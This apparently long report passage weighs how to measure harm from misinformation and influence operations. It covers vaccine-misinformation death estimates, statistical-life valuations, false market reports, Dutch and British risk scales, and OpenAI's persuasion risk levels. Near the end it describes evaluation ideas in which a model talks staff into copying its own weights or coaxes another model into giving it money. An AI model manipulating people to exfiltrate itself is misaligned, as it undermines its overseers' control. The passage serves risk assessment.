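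Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing a single piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A review by the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. These findings are consistent with the Facebook estimate, because a small effect multiplied by hundreds of millions of views can still change many decisions. But the total depends on an effect that is hard to measure precisely.

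### Deaths from misinformation in Canada

Allen and her colleagues estimated only the effect on vaccinations, but the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimated deaths. The council, a non-profit that assesses scientific evidence for public policy, modelled what would have happened in Canada between March and November 2021 if misinformation had not put people off vaccination.

It started from people's beliefs. About 2.35 million Canadians delayed or refused vaccination because they thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, as CHEK News reports. The model compared the actual epidemic with one in which those people had got vaccinated when they were eligible. The second epidemic had:

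- 198,000 fewer cases
- 13,000 fewer hospital admissions, including 3,500 to intensive care
- 2,800 fewer deaths
- C$299 million less in hospital costs

The council calls these figures conservative because they leave out doctors' fees, outpatient treatment, long COVID and lost wages. The cost estimate is conservative for that reason, but the estimate of deaths may be too high. The model treats misinformation as the cause of every refusal to be vaccinated by someone who thought the disease was a hoax or exaggerated. Some of these people may have already distrusted the government or disliked vaccines, and adopted the belief later to justify refusing. They might have refused even without the misinformation.

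If only a quarter of the 2.35 million would otherwise have got vaccinated, the estimate would fall to about 700 deaths, assuming deaths fell in proportion. The survey data can't show whether the right share is a quarter or nearly all. The Council of Canadian Academies itself calls it a formidable challenge to isolate the effect of misinformation on any one decision, because access to services, past experience and trust in doctors also influence health decisions.

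The Facebook vaccine study has experimental evidence that headlines change intentions, but its figure for the effect on behaviour is a guess. The Canadian study starts from people who actually went without a vaccine, but it relies on an assumption about why they did. Neither study estimates the contribution of an organised influence operation, and the most viewed link on Facebook came from a newspaper.

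### A worked example

The same steps can produce a rough estimate for an imaginary campaign against a vaccine:

deaths = N × d × m

The expected number of deaths from a campaign that discourages vaccination is N × d × m, where N is the number of people exposed, d is the fall in the share who get vaccinated, and m is the added risk of death from going unvaccinated. Suppose 10 million people see the campaign, vaccination among them falls by 0.5 percentage points, and going unvaccinated adds 0.2 percentage points to a person's risk of death. Then 50,000 fewer people get vaccinated, which leads to an expected 100 additional deaths.

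These values are invented but not extreme. A fall of 0.5 points lies between the Facebook study's estimates for flagged and unflagged links, though those estimates are for intentions. The Canadian model has 2,800 deaths among 2.35 million people, or about 0.12%, so a 0.2% risk of death is somewhat high. The risk could be very different for another disease or age group. COVID-19, for example, is far more dangerous at 80 than at 25.

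| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fall in vaccination | 0.1 pp | 0.5 pp | 1 pp |
| Added risk of death | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Missed vaccinations | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths | 5 | 100 | 500 |

The high estimate is 100 times the low one, although no single factor varies more than tenfold. The formula also leaves out that people who merely delay vaccination are at risk only until they get it, which would lower the number of deaths, and that unvaccinated people can infect others, which would raise it.

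Nobody could check the middle estimate against death records. In a rich country, about 90,000 of every 10 million people die each year, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 300, so an extra 100 deaths would be too few to detect. Researchers could narrow the count to deaths from the disease in question, but they would still need to know which of the dead had skipped vaccination because of the campaign.

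### The value of a statistical life

Governments often have to compare deaths with money, for instance when deciding whether a safer road is worth its cost. Many use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

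Economists estimate this figure by scaling up people's choices about small risks, using surveys and the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. It is not the price of a particular person's life. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die, and a rescue service does not stop looking for a lost sailor when the search reaches that cost.

If each death is valued at $10 million, the 100 deaths in the middle example amount to $1 billion. The low and high estimates come to $50 million and $5 billion. US federal agencies have generally used somewhat higher values in recent years, up to about $14 million, and that top value would raise the middle figure to $1.4 billion. Britain's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million, which would give a much smaller total of a little over £200 million for the same deaths.

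The method also gives lower values in poorer countries, because it starts from what people are able to pay. An analyst using the usual income adjustment would value 50,000 deaths in Rwanda at far less than 50,000 deaths in Canada. This is a strong reason, when judging how bad a propaganda campaign was, to report the number of deaths as well as the sum, or to use the same value for every death.

Age raises a similar difficulty, because the people who die of COVID-19 are mostly old and some economists prefer to value the years of life lost. If a year is worth $500,000 and each victim would have lived another ten years, a death costs $5 million, which halves the total for the middle example.

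The result usually depends more on what an analyst counts than on which of these values they use. The Canadian estimate of C$299 million covers only hospital costs. Valuing the same 2,800 deaths at C$10 million each gives C$28 billion, nearly 100 times as much, though either figure can accurately be called a cost of misinformation.

Actual payments can be counted without putting a value on a life. The Council of Canadian Academies cites an estimate that inappropriate prescriptions of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, cost private US insurers about US$130 million a year and their patients another US$82 million. The estimate doesn't show how many of the patients asked for the drug because of something false they had read.

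### False reports and share prices

Financial markets seem to offer an even more direct measure, because share prices react to news within seconds. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 1%, cutting the companies' combined value by about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

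On 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably made with AI, and several accounts that shared it had blue ticks, which users could buy by then. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% but recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion.

The $136 billion is a poor measure of harm because most shareholders did not sell. Their shares fell for a few minutes and then recovered. People who sold during the dip lost money, but whoever bought from them gained the same amount. Suppose investors sold $2 billion of shares at prices that were on average 0.5% too low. The sellers lost $10 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the $136 billion, and society lost almost nothing. If the hackers had bet on the fall, the $10 million would be closer to theft than to lost wealth.

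Longer dips are harder to interpret. In December 2017, ABC News wrongly reported that Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, would testify that Trump had told him to contact Russian officials during the 2016 campaign. *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (Cavazos, 2019) reports that the S&P 500 lost $341 billion in 28 minutes, but that the loss had shrunk to $51 billion by the end of the day. ABC corrected the story only after that, so investors must have been responding to something else as well during most of the recovery. The remaining $51 billion loss may have had nothing to do with ABC. The false report was also a mistake rather than a deliberate fake.

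False reports can do lasting damage to a single business. Cavazos mentions a London restaurant whose revenue halved after a fake news site accused it of serving human meat. The cost to society was smaller than the cost to the owner, since the customers presumably ate somewhere else. A rumour about a bank could do much more harm. Shares in Britain's Metro Bank fell by 11% in 2019 after false claims on social media that it was in financial trouble. If enough customers believe such a claim and withdraw their money, they can cause the failure they fear, and the loss does not reverse when the truth comes out.

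### Where the $78 billion comes from

Articles and presentations often put the worldwide cost of fake news at $78 billion a year. For example, *The Financial Drain of Misinformation* (2021), from the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), attributes this estimate to a 2019 study and says that most of the loss comes from stock market volatility. CHEQ, a company that sells protection against online advertising fraud, commissioned the study from Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore.

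Cavazos reached the total by adding seven items:

| Item | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | $39 billion | An assumed 0.05% of the value of all the world's shares |
| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | Losses of US retirement savers through bad advice |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | The expected size in 2022 of the wider market for managing and analysing social media |
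| Public health | $9 billion | The cost of vaccine-preventable diseases among US adults |
| Platform safety | $3 billion | Apparently Facebook's safety budget, which Mark Zuckerberg said was larger than Twitter's revenue |
| Political spending | $400 million | 2% of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $250 million | Apparently advertising on extremist and disinformation sites |

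The largest item, half of the total, is an assumption. Cavazos says that an analysis of past cases puts up to 0.05% of stock market value at risk, but he doesn't show how he got that percentage. He then counts the full 0.05% of $78 trillion, or $39 billion, as a loss every year, although in one of the cases he describes, the ABC report, most of the fall reversed the same day. If he had used 0.005%, the item would be $3.9 billion and the total about $43 billion.

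The other large items mostly measure something broader than fake news. The $9 billion covers illness from all missed adult vaccinations, including those missed because of cost, forgetfulness or lack of a doctor. The $17 billion comes from research on financial advisers, some of whom had conflicts of interest. The reputation figure covers a whole market, and Cavazos acknowledges that reputation management is only one part of it. He also adds figures for one country to global figures.

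Political spending, the item most relevant to influence operations, makes up about 0.5% of the total. Cavazos estimated this item by assuming that fake news receives 2% of campaign budgets, because false articles made up about 2% of political news. This would measure what propagandists pay, not the harm they do. By the same reasoning, the IRA's American advertisements, which cost about $100,000, would have done about $100,000 of harm.

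The $78 billion is therefore not usable even as a rough estimate of harm. Cavazos calls it conservative, and the true cost could be higher, since he leaves out most countries and nearly all damage to politics. But there is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the overestimates.

Newer totals have similar problems. According to EMARKETER's *Disinformation's $417 billion price tag*, the consulting firm Sopra Steria put the global cost of disinformation at $417 billion for 2024. More than half of this, $227 billion, is consumer spending influenced by fake reviews, which isn't the same as lost money. Someone who buys a $100 kettle because of a fake review still has a kettle, and their loss is how much less it is worth to them than the one they would otherwise have bought.

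### Putting a price on democratic damage

None of these totals includes damage to democracy, which might be the most expensive result of an influence operation. Economists can put a price on the complete loss of democracy because they have estimated how much democracy adds to national income.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% in the long run. It compares countries that became democracies with countries that did not, using data from 1960 to 2010. The main difficulty is that dictatorships often fall during economic crises, so an ordinary recovery afterwards could look like a benefit of democracy. The paper therefore adjusts for each country's income in the years before the change, as well as for any fixed differences between countries. It gets similar results when it gives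 more weight to non-democracies that resembled the countries that changed, and when it uses waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change.

The United States economy is roughly $30 trillion a year, and 20% of that is $6 trillion. If an influence operation raised the chance of losing democracy by 1 percentage point, the expected cost would seem to be 1% of the $6 trillion, or $60 billion a year.

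This slightly overstates the loss, because the 20% is a gain on the lower, non-democratic level of income. A democracy with an income of $30 trillion would have had $25 trillion without the gain (30 divided by 1.2), so it would lose $5 trillion and the expected cost is $50 billion. The loss would also be gradual, since the researchers' summary in ProMarket (2018) describes the gain as building up over roughly 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, an expected loss of $50 billion in 30 years is worth about $21 billion today.

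The calculation also assumes that losing democracy harms an economy as much as gaining it helps, and that a result based largely on poorer countries applies to a rich country with much older institutions. Either assumption could be far off. But the estimate depends even more on the assumed 1 percentage point.

 

Nobody has estimated how much any influence operation changed a country's chance of losing democracy, and the expected cost changes in direct proportion to that number:

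| Added chance of losing democracy | Expected cost per year in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.001 pp | $50 million |
| 0.01 pp | $500 million |
| 0.1 pp | $5 billion |
| 1 pp | $50 billion |

No existing data would settle an argument between someone who thinks alarm about propaganda is overblown, who could defend the first row, and an alarmed official, who could defend the last. The studies of 2016 estimated changes in votes and opinions, but a vote shift would lead to a collapse of democracy only through further steps, which are even harder to estimate than the election result. Most elections that a foreign power tries to influence leave the country a democracy, whoever wins.

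Collecting more data would not help much. Suppose that 1% of democracies normally break down in the years after an election, and that an influence operation raises this to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 elections with such an operation and another 2,300 without one to detect the difference reliably, by the same kind of sample-size calculation as for the 2016 studies. They would also have to assume that operators choose their targets at random, but operators probably prefer countries whose politics are already unstable.

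Researchers could instead ask experts for their best guesses. That would make the assumption explicit, but if the experts' answers ranged from 0.001 to 1 percentage point, the estimated cost would range from $50 million to $50 billion a year.

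## Why political persuasion fits neither unit, and which scales avoid them

The studies of vaccines and radio propaganda examined persuasion that ended in deaths, which count as a loss whoever dies. Most political persuasion ends in a changed opinion or vote, and critics give several reasons why neither deaths nor dollars can measure that. Some of these reasons concern how much the damage matters, while others concern only how little anyone knows about its cause.

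### Votes have winners and losers

When deception swings an election, one candidate's supporters lose and the other's gain. An analyst could measure the net effect by estimating what each candidate's policies would do to incomes, health and safety, but this requires judging which candidate would govern better, a decision the election was meant to leave to voters.

Measuring harm by what the result is worth to voters seems more neutral, but it can count a deceptive campaign as a benefit. Suppose 5.1 million people supported candidate A before a covert campaign, 4.9 million supported candidate B, and each would have paid $100 to see their candidate win. If the campaign swings the election to B, A's original supporters lose $510 million and B's gain $490 million, so the net harm is $20 million, or $2 per voter. If B's supporters would each have paid $200, they would gain $980 million, and the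 deception would count as a net benefit of $470 million. Few people would accept that answer, even if they preferred B. The method also has to use preferences from before the campaign, because voters won over to B by a false story would be pleased that B won.

Economists have a good reply, which is to value fair elections instead of a particular winner. They already use stated-preference valuation to price things that nobody buys, such as an unspoilt coastline, by asking people what they would pay to protect them. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans whether they would vote for a programme to prevent a similar spill if it cost their household a stated amount. The median household was willing to pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across the country, although most respondents would probably never visit that coast.

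A survey could do the same for elections by asking people whether they would pay a one-off tax to keep covert foreign campaigns out of the next one, varying the amount at random. If half of 130 million households accepted a tax of $20, the median willingness to pay would be $20 per household, or $2.6 billion in total. Respondents would not know which side the next campaign would favour, so the price would not depend on who ought to win. This matters because Tomz and Weeks found that Americans minded foreign interference more when it helped the other party.

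The weakness of such surveys is that people's answers often barely change with the size of the problem. In an experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Voters might likewise offer $20 to stop a campaign whether it changes 100 votes or 100,000. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could still give courts a useful starting point for assessing environmental damage.

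Respondents asked about influence operations would also be valuing the harm they imagine. After a month of headlines about Russian trolls, they would probably offer to pay more, even if the trolls had changed no votes. Stated preferences could therefore give a rough price for fair elections in general, but they can't show how much of that value a particular campaign destroyed.

### The same shift can help or harm

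A persuasive effect measures how far a belief moves, and a move of the same size can be an improvement or a loss. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

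Later experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that a model could promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could debunk them. If a developer measured only how much people's beliefs changed, a model that debunked conspiracy theories and one that promoted them would get similar scores, and a safety rule that capped the score would restrict both.

One way to score persuasion is to count movement towards the truth as a benefit and movement away from it as a harm. This works well for questions like whether the moon landing happened or a vaccine is safe. It doesn't work for the right level of income tax, where an argument can move people 10 points using only accurate facts and nobody can say whether they are now closer to the truth. Much of what campaigns argue about is like income tax in this respect.

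Another approach counts a change of opinion as harmful only if the person would reject it after learning who was behind the message and hearing the best reply. Researchers could persuade people, then reveal the source, present the opposing case, and measure how much of the change disappears. If a covert chatbot moves people by 10 points and 7 of those points disappear, then 7 points is a fair estimate of the effect of the deception and one-sidedness, though some people may retreat because they are annoyed at being tricked rather than because they find the arguments weaker.

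### A small shift may change nothing or everything

A campaign that changes 10,000 votes doesn't change who wins if the margin is 500,000, but it decides the election if the margin is 5,000. It seems strange to assign the same harm to both, and equally strange for one more vote to raise the harm from zero to enormous.

The usual answer is expected value, which multiplies the harm of an outcome by its probability. Before the election nobody knows the exact margin, so even a small shift has some chance of being decisive. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that chance is approximately:

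chance of changing the winner ≈ s × e^(−m² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Here s is the campaign's effect on the margin, m is the forecast lead of the candidate it opposes, and σ is the typical forecast error, all in percentage points. With a forecast error of 4 points, a campaign that moves the margin by 0.2 points has about a 2% chance of changing the result of a tied race. If the candidate it opposes leads by 8 points, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

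Using an expected value deals with the threshold. The law treats drunk drivers in the same way, since police arrest them whether or not they have hit anyone. But an expected value is only useful for judging a campaign in advance or comparing policies against such campaigns. A court deciding whether to annul an election, like Romania's in 2024, can't use a 2% chance calculated beforehand to determine whether the campaign changed the result. The formula also doesn't specify how bad it is to elect the wrong winner, so that value has to come from somewhere else.

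### Slow damage with many causes

Harm that is slow and has many sources can still be counted in deaths or money, if those features are the only obstacle. Propaganda may wear down trust over years, with no single post or campaign doing much of the damage. Air pollution also does its damage gradually and from many sources, and governments routinely count the deaths it causes. A doctor can't tell whether dirty air caused a particular heart attack, but epidemiologists can compare large numbers of people who breathe more and less of it, and work out how much the death rate rises with each increase in pollution.

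Influence operations have no equivalent of the relationship between dose and response used for pollution. Pollution monitors measure the dose every hour in thousands of places, and death certificates record the outcome. Nobody has comparable records of how much propaganda people see, and each country has only one national government for them to trust or distrust. This shortage of data may keep the estimates poor for decades, but it is not a fault in the units.

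Ordinary counterfactuals also work badly when several campaigns act together. If three covert campaigns each take 20,000 votes off a candidate's lead of 30,000, any two of them are enough to reverse the result. Removing any one campaign would therefore leave the outcome unchanged, so each appears to have made no difference when assessed separately, although together they changed the winner.

The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to divide a joint effect. For every order in which the campaigns could have arrived, the change is credited to the campaign whose arrival tips the result. Here that is always the second to arrive, and each campaign comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. This convention is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of every campaign's effect, including campaigns nobody has detected.

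### Deception that persuades nobody

The impostors on Telegram wronged the Iranian activist's contacts even if none of them changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues call such process harm *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it. This harm would be zero if measured in deaths or lost income.

Money has some use as a unit here. Courts sometimes award damages for an insult or an invasion of privacy without proof that the victim lost income, and a survey could ask what people would pay to avoid being deceived. But courts set these sums by convention, and the amounts vary widely between countries.

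A society can forbid deception without measuring its results, which is a better reply and the one that best supports the Romanian court's decision. Lawmakers can ban posing as an ordinary citizen without taking a view on who should win. Investigators can enforce the ban using evidence of what the operator did, which is much easier to get than evidence of what the audience later thought.

A rule doesn't measure how bad a violation is, which was also the drawback in Romania. Someone still has to judge whether a thousand fake accounts that nobody reads are worse than one cloned account that fools 50 people. The rule also doesn't cover honest persuasion on a very large scale. If a company openly slanted its assistant towards one party and supported every argument with true facts, it could shift far more votes than a Russian troll farm without deceiving anybody.

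### What perfect data would settle

Two of the difficulties, the threshold and slow damage, are problems of measurement. Neither would remain if we had a complete record of what would have happened without a given campaign, including every vote and every person's trust in the courts. The record would show whether the winner changed, and it would trace slow damage to its causes, though people might still argue about how to divide the blame among several campaigns.

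The record would not show whether the new winner was worse, whether a shift on income tax was an improvement, or how much it matters that a campaign tried to deceive people who ignored it. These questions require value judgments, so no experiment can answer them.

The two kinds of problem can occur separately. People widely agree that deaths caused by vaccine misinformation are bad, but they disagree about how many it caused. The deception by the cloned Telegram account is well documented, but it is unclear how much weight to give it. A shifted vote involves both problems, so it is much harder to quantify than either example. The reasons above therefore don't show that political persuasion does little damage. They also don't show that the damage is large but can't be measured, since the same reasons would apply to a campaign that achieved nothing.

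### How the Netherlands grades damage to democracy

Governments have to compare propaganda with floods and epidemics anyway, because they pay for protection against all of them from one budget. Some use graded scales that include deaths and costs among many other criteria. A detailed example is ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*. ANV, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, has seven core organisations, including the public health institute, an economics institute and both Dutch intelligence services. The Dutch government's strategy for 2026–2030 still treats the assessment as part of its national security framework.

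ANV wrote more than 60 short scenarios describing how a threat might unfold and asked experts to grade each one on 18 criteria, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). The criteria are grouped under six national interests: territory, physical safety, the economy, ecology, social and political stability, and the international legal order.

Damage to the democratic system has no natural unit, so ANV breaks it into five parts: political representation, public administration, public order and security, the independent courts, and constitutional rights and freedoms. The experts judge whether the scenario would cause lasting damage to each part, and whether that damage would be limited or considerable. ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring guide, turns their answers into a grade. In simplified form, the democracy grades line up with the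 others like this:

| Grade | Deaths | Costs | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Limited, to one or two parts |
| B | 10 to 100 | Up to €500 million | Limited, to three or four parts |
| C | 100 to 1,000 | Up to €5 billion | Considerable, to one or two parts |
| D | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to €50 billion | Considerable, to three or four parts |
| E | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Considerable, to all five parts |

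If a scenario causes both limited and considerable damage, the higher level applies when at least half of the affected parts suffer considerable damage. Limited damage that lasts more than six months raises the grade by one.

The guide says that its criteria for social and political stability don't aim at measurable units. It also notes that an event such as a riot after a police shooting might deepen hostility between groups or begin an improvement. The guide therefore tells experts to ignore a brief outburst of anger, or grade it A, and to look for a lasting change in how people live together.

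### A Russian operation beside a pandemic

ANV's *Themarapportage ongewenste inmenging en beïnvloeding democratische rechtsstaat* (2022), a companion report on foreign interference, shows how this works for an influence operation. In its Russian scenario, Russia steers refugees towards the borders of the European Union while the Dutch argue about migration during a new wave of COVID-19. A deepfake then appears to show the prime minister, the health minister and a leading pandemic adviser privately blaming migrants for the rise in infections. Established media pick it up before anyone can prove it is fake. People throw petrol bombs at mosques and riot in areas where many migrants live.

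The experts expected fewer than ten deaths (A) and costs of €50 million to €500 million (B), mostly from housing refugees and from the violence. On deaths and money alone, this would be a minor event. But they rated damage to democracy D because they expected the deepfake and other disinformation to considerably reduce confidence in politicians and public administration. They also rated hostility between groups and human rights violations D, although the violations came largely from European countries illegally turning refugees back at the border.

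ANV rated the scenario's overall impact "serious", the middle of its five levels, and called the scenario "very likely" within five years. It rated a pandemic somewhat worse than COVID-19 "catastrophic" but only "somewhat likely", and the impact of a cyberattack on a cloud computing provider "very serious". All three were among the nine scenarios that ranked highest on impact and likelihood combined.

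ANV didn't multiply its likelihood and impact ratings, but a rough calculation helps explain how a deepfake and riots can appear in the same list as a pandemic. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 50%, and "somewhat likely" means 0.5 to 5%, so the Russian operation would be 10 to 200 times as likely as the pandemic. If each impact level were ten times as bad as the one below, the pandemic, two levels higher, would be 100 times as harmful, and the expected harms would be broadly similar. However, ANV's experts judge the likelihood of deliberate threats by how plausible a scenario seems, not by calculating a percentage.

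The D for democracy is also uncertain. If the experts had expected only limited damage to three parts of the system, the grade would have been C for damage lasting more than six months and B otherwise. Each step on the scale is worth ten times the last, so D is worth 100 times as much as B. The choice between them depends on how much trust one deepfake would destroy and for how long, which no study has measured. The grades allow ANV to value damage without a price, but they don't supply the missing evidence about causes.

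The experts' sessions were also in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The experts thought Russia probably could not yet make deepfakes as good as the one in the scenario.

### Slow campaigns and deception as such

ANV calls foreign influence a "slow burn" because many small and often legal actions can add up until one country depends on another. Its scenarios describe events within five years, so they are poorly suited to this gradual build-up. For developments that may take 10 to 20 years, ANV adds a written discussion without grades. The method is therefore better at comparing single events, such as a deepfake and a flood, than at comparing either with a decade of propaganda.

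The Dutch guide's criterion for digital security is a useful precedent for measuring process harm. It grades unauthorised access to computer networks regardless of what the intruder does with that access, and raises the grade one step if the intruder has a political or ideological aim. The guide counts any resulting disruption or cost separately, under other criteria.

A similar criterion could cover deceiving citizens. Experts could grade how many people an operation deceived, how closely it dealt with them and whether it had a political aim, and leave any change in votes or trust to the existing criteria. Currently, the deepfake in the Russian scenario gets no grade for digital security, because making and spreading it didn't require breaking into anything. The nearest criterion is violation of a state's sovereignty, under which a disinformation campaign gets an A, or a B if the state responsible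 is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, as Russia is.

### The British register

The UK's National Risk Register also grades a "reasonable worst-case" version of each risk, but it covers damage to democracy less directly. The 2023 edition scores seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The government then combines the scores. Public behaviour includes outrage, and essential services include those of government, but there is no separate heading for damage to the democratic system. Experts who expected a campaign to undermine confidence in elections without causing riots or stopping any services would find it hard to give that campaign a high score.

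The register also focuses on acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. It separates these from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, society or national security over time, and it mentions disinformation as one of the problems that AI could make worse. The British government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025. Treating slow damage separately is sensible, but it makes propaganda harder to compare directly with a pandemic than it is in the Dutch assessment.

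Even the shared criteria reflect different judgements. The top British grade for deaths starts at 1,000 and the top Dutch grade at 10,000, although Britain has almost four times as many people.

### What the weights decide

A graded scale still has to combine many grades into one ranking, which brings back the comparison with deaths and money that it seemed to avoid. In the Dutch table, the lower limit for a D is 1,000 deaths or €5 billion. If both criteria have equal weight, one death counts as much as €5 million, and the same ratio holds at every grade. A D for democracy then counts as much as the loss of at least 1,000 lives. Whoever draws up the table and the weights chooses that exchange rate, even if they never state it.

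ANV's grades show how much depends on the choice. The table below compares the Russian operation with two other ANV scenarios, using only four criteria. In one, China covertly pressures the Netherlands over a construction project in the Pacific. The experts graded that scenario A for deaths, C for costs, C for democracy and B for digital security. The other is the attack on a cloud provider, which ANV describes as doing the maximum damage to digital security and hardly any other damage, so the table gives it an E for digital security and zero for the other three criteria. The points and weights are invented. An A is worth 1 point, and each higher grade is worth ten times the one below.

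| Weights | Cloud attack | Russian operation | Chinese pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four criteria equal | **2,500** | 253 | 53 |
| Deaths and costs only, equally | 0 | 6 | **51** |
| Democracy 85%, the others 5% each | 500 | **851** | 91 |

The top-ranked risk depends on the weights. An analyst who counts only deaths and costs would rank the Russian operation far below the Chinese pressure, because a trade boycott costs more than a riot, while one who cares mostly about democracy would rank the Russian operation first.

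The spacing of the grades matters as much. If grades A to E were worth 1 to 5 points, equal weights would put the Chinese pressure first with an average of 2.25, followed by the Russian operation with 1.75 and the cloud attack with 1.25, reversing the order in the first row. A tenfold step has a clear meaning for deaths, but nobody can say what ten times as much damage to democracy means.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on whether they apply to criteria or to national interests. The Dutch method has five criteria for the international legal order and only one for ecology, so weighting the criteria equally gives the international legal order 28% of the total and ecology 6%. Weighting the national interests equally gives each of them 17%.

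In the Netherlands, a working group within ANV maintains the method, invited experts assign the grades, and the government decides which risks deserve priority. The intelligence services in ANV's core know more about foreign interference than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in how seriously ministers take it. Voters, whose democracy the grades describe, have no direct part in the process. A government could ask a representative sample of voters to choose the weights, which would be a form of stated preference that doesn't use money. It would probably run into the same difficulty as the survey about birds, because people would have to say how much worse a D is than a C.

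ANV publishes the individual grades with the experts' reasons, so a critic who thinks the D for democracy is too high, or that democracy deserves more weight, can redo the ranking. A risk that stays near the top under many different sets of weights is a safer priority than one that ranks high under only one. With only these four criteria, none of the three scenarios stays near the top that consistently.

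## Deciding whether persuasion belongs among tracked AI risks

ANV could give a Russian influence operation a middling grade and still keep it on the same list as a pandemic. Each of the largest AI companies publishes a safety framework, which describes how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The companies make a cruder choice than ANV, since they usually either include a risk in the framework or leave it out. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 to April 2025. Five months after it stopped, Google DeepMind added a closely related risk to its own framework.

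OpenAI's documents support only part of the conclusion that it removed persuasion from its tracked risks because of the units it uses to measure harm. Its explanation refers to a severe-harm threshold stated in deaths and dollars, and the harm from political persuasion is hard to measure in either.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It set four risk levels for each category, and the levels for persuasion compared the model with human persuaders.

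| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | A large, cheap workforce for campaigns, scams and biased journalism |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
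| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. The framework's first worked example was a model that reached High for persuasion. OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and protect it from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operators.

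The levels compared models with people because a strong one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast takes a lot of human work, while a model can produce anything up to its own standard at almost no cost. That reasoning is sensible, but the upper levels were nearly impossible to test. OpenAI didn't explain who counts as a country-wide change agent, and no experiment can randomly assign people to a conversation with one. In the 2026 contest against expert persuaders, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, so the models were clearly above Medium on the conversation standard. It is unknown whether they had reached High. Critical is easier to rule out, because about half of the people who initially opposed a position still did not support it after talking to the AI.

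The category also covered much more than politics. Only a few of the possible tests OpenAI used to illustrate it concerned political opinion. Others would have measured whether a model could raise donations, get people to install a browser extension, write a phishing email that fooled employees, or talk staff into copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another would have checked whether a biology lab approved subtly dangerous research proposals.

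### The tests OpenAI ran

OpenAI published persuasion ratings with its major releases from GPT-4o onwards. The 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report on the model, compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, although it was more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI judged that the model's text had only just crossed from Low to Medium risk.

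The GPT-4o System Card rated the persuasion risk from the model's voice as Low. In the study, more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race either heard a recording or had a conversation, with either the model or a human speaking. The model's recordings shifted opinion 78% as much as the human ones, and its conversations 65% as much. A week later, the effects of the model's recordings and conversations were both close to zero.

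Later tests were quicker to run but further from what OpenAI was worried about. For the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI took posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, had the models write replies, and asked evaluators to compare them with replies written by people. A model's reply had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a person's. But the evaluators were rating how persuasive a reply seemed, and OpenAI did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind. In another test, one model tried to persuade a second model to give it money, and GPT-4.5 did well by asking for only two or three dollars at a time. This test may help predict scams against AI agents, but it is a poor guide to how voters behave.

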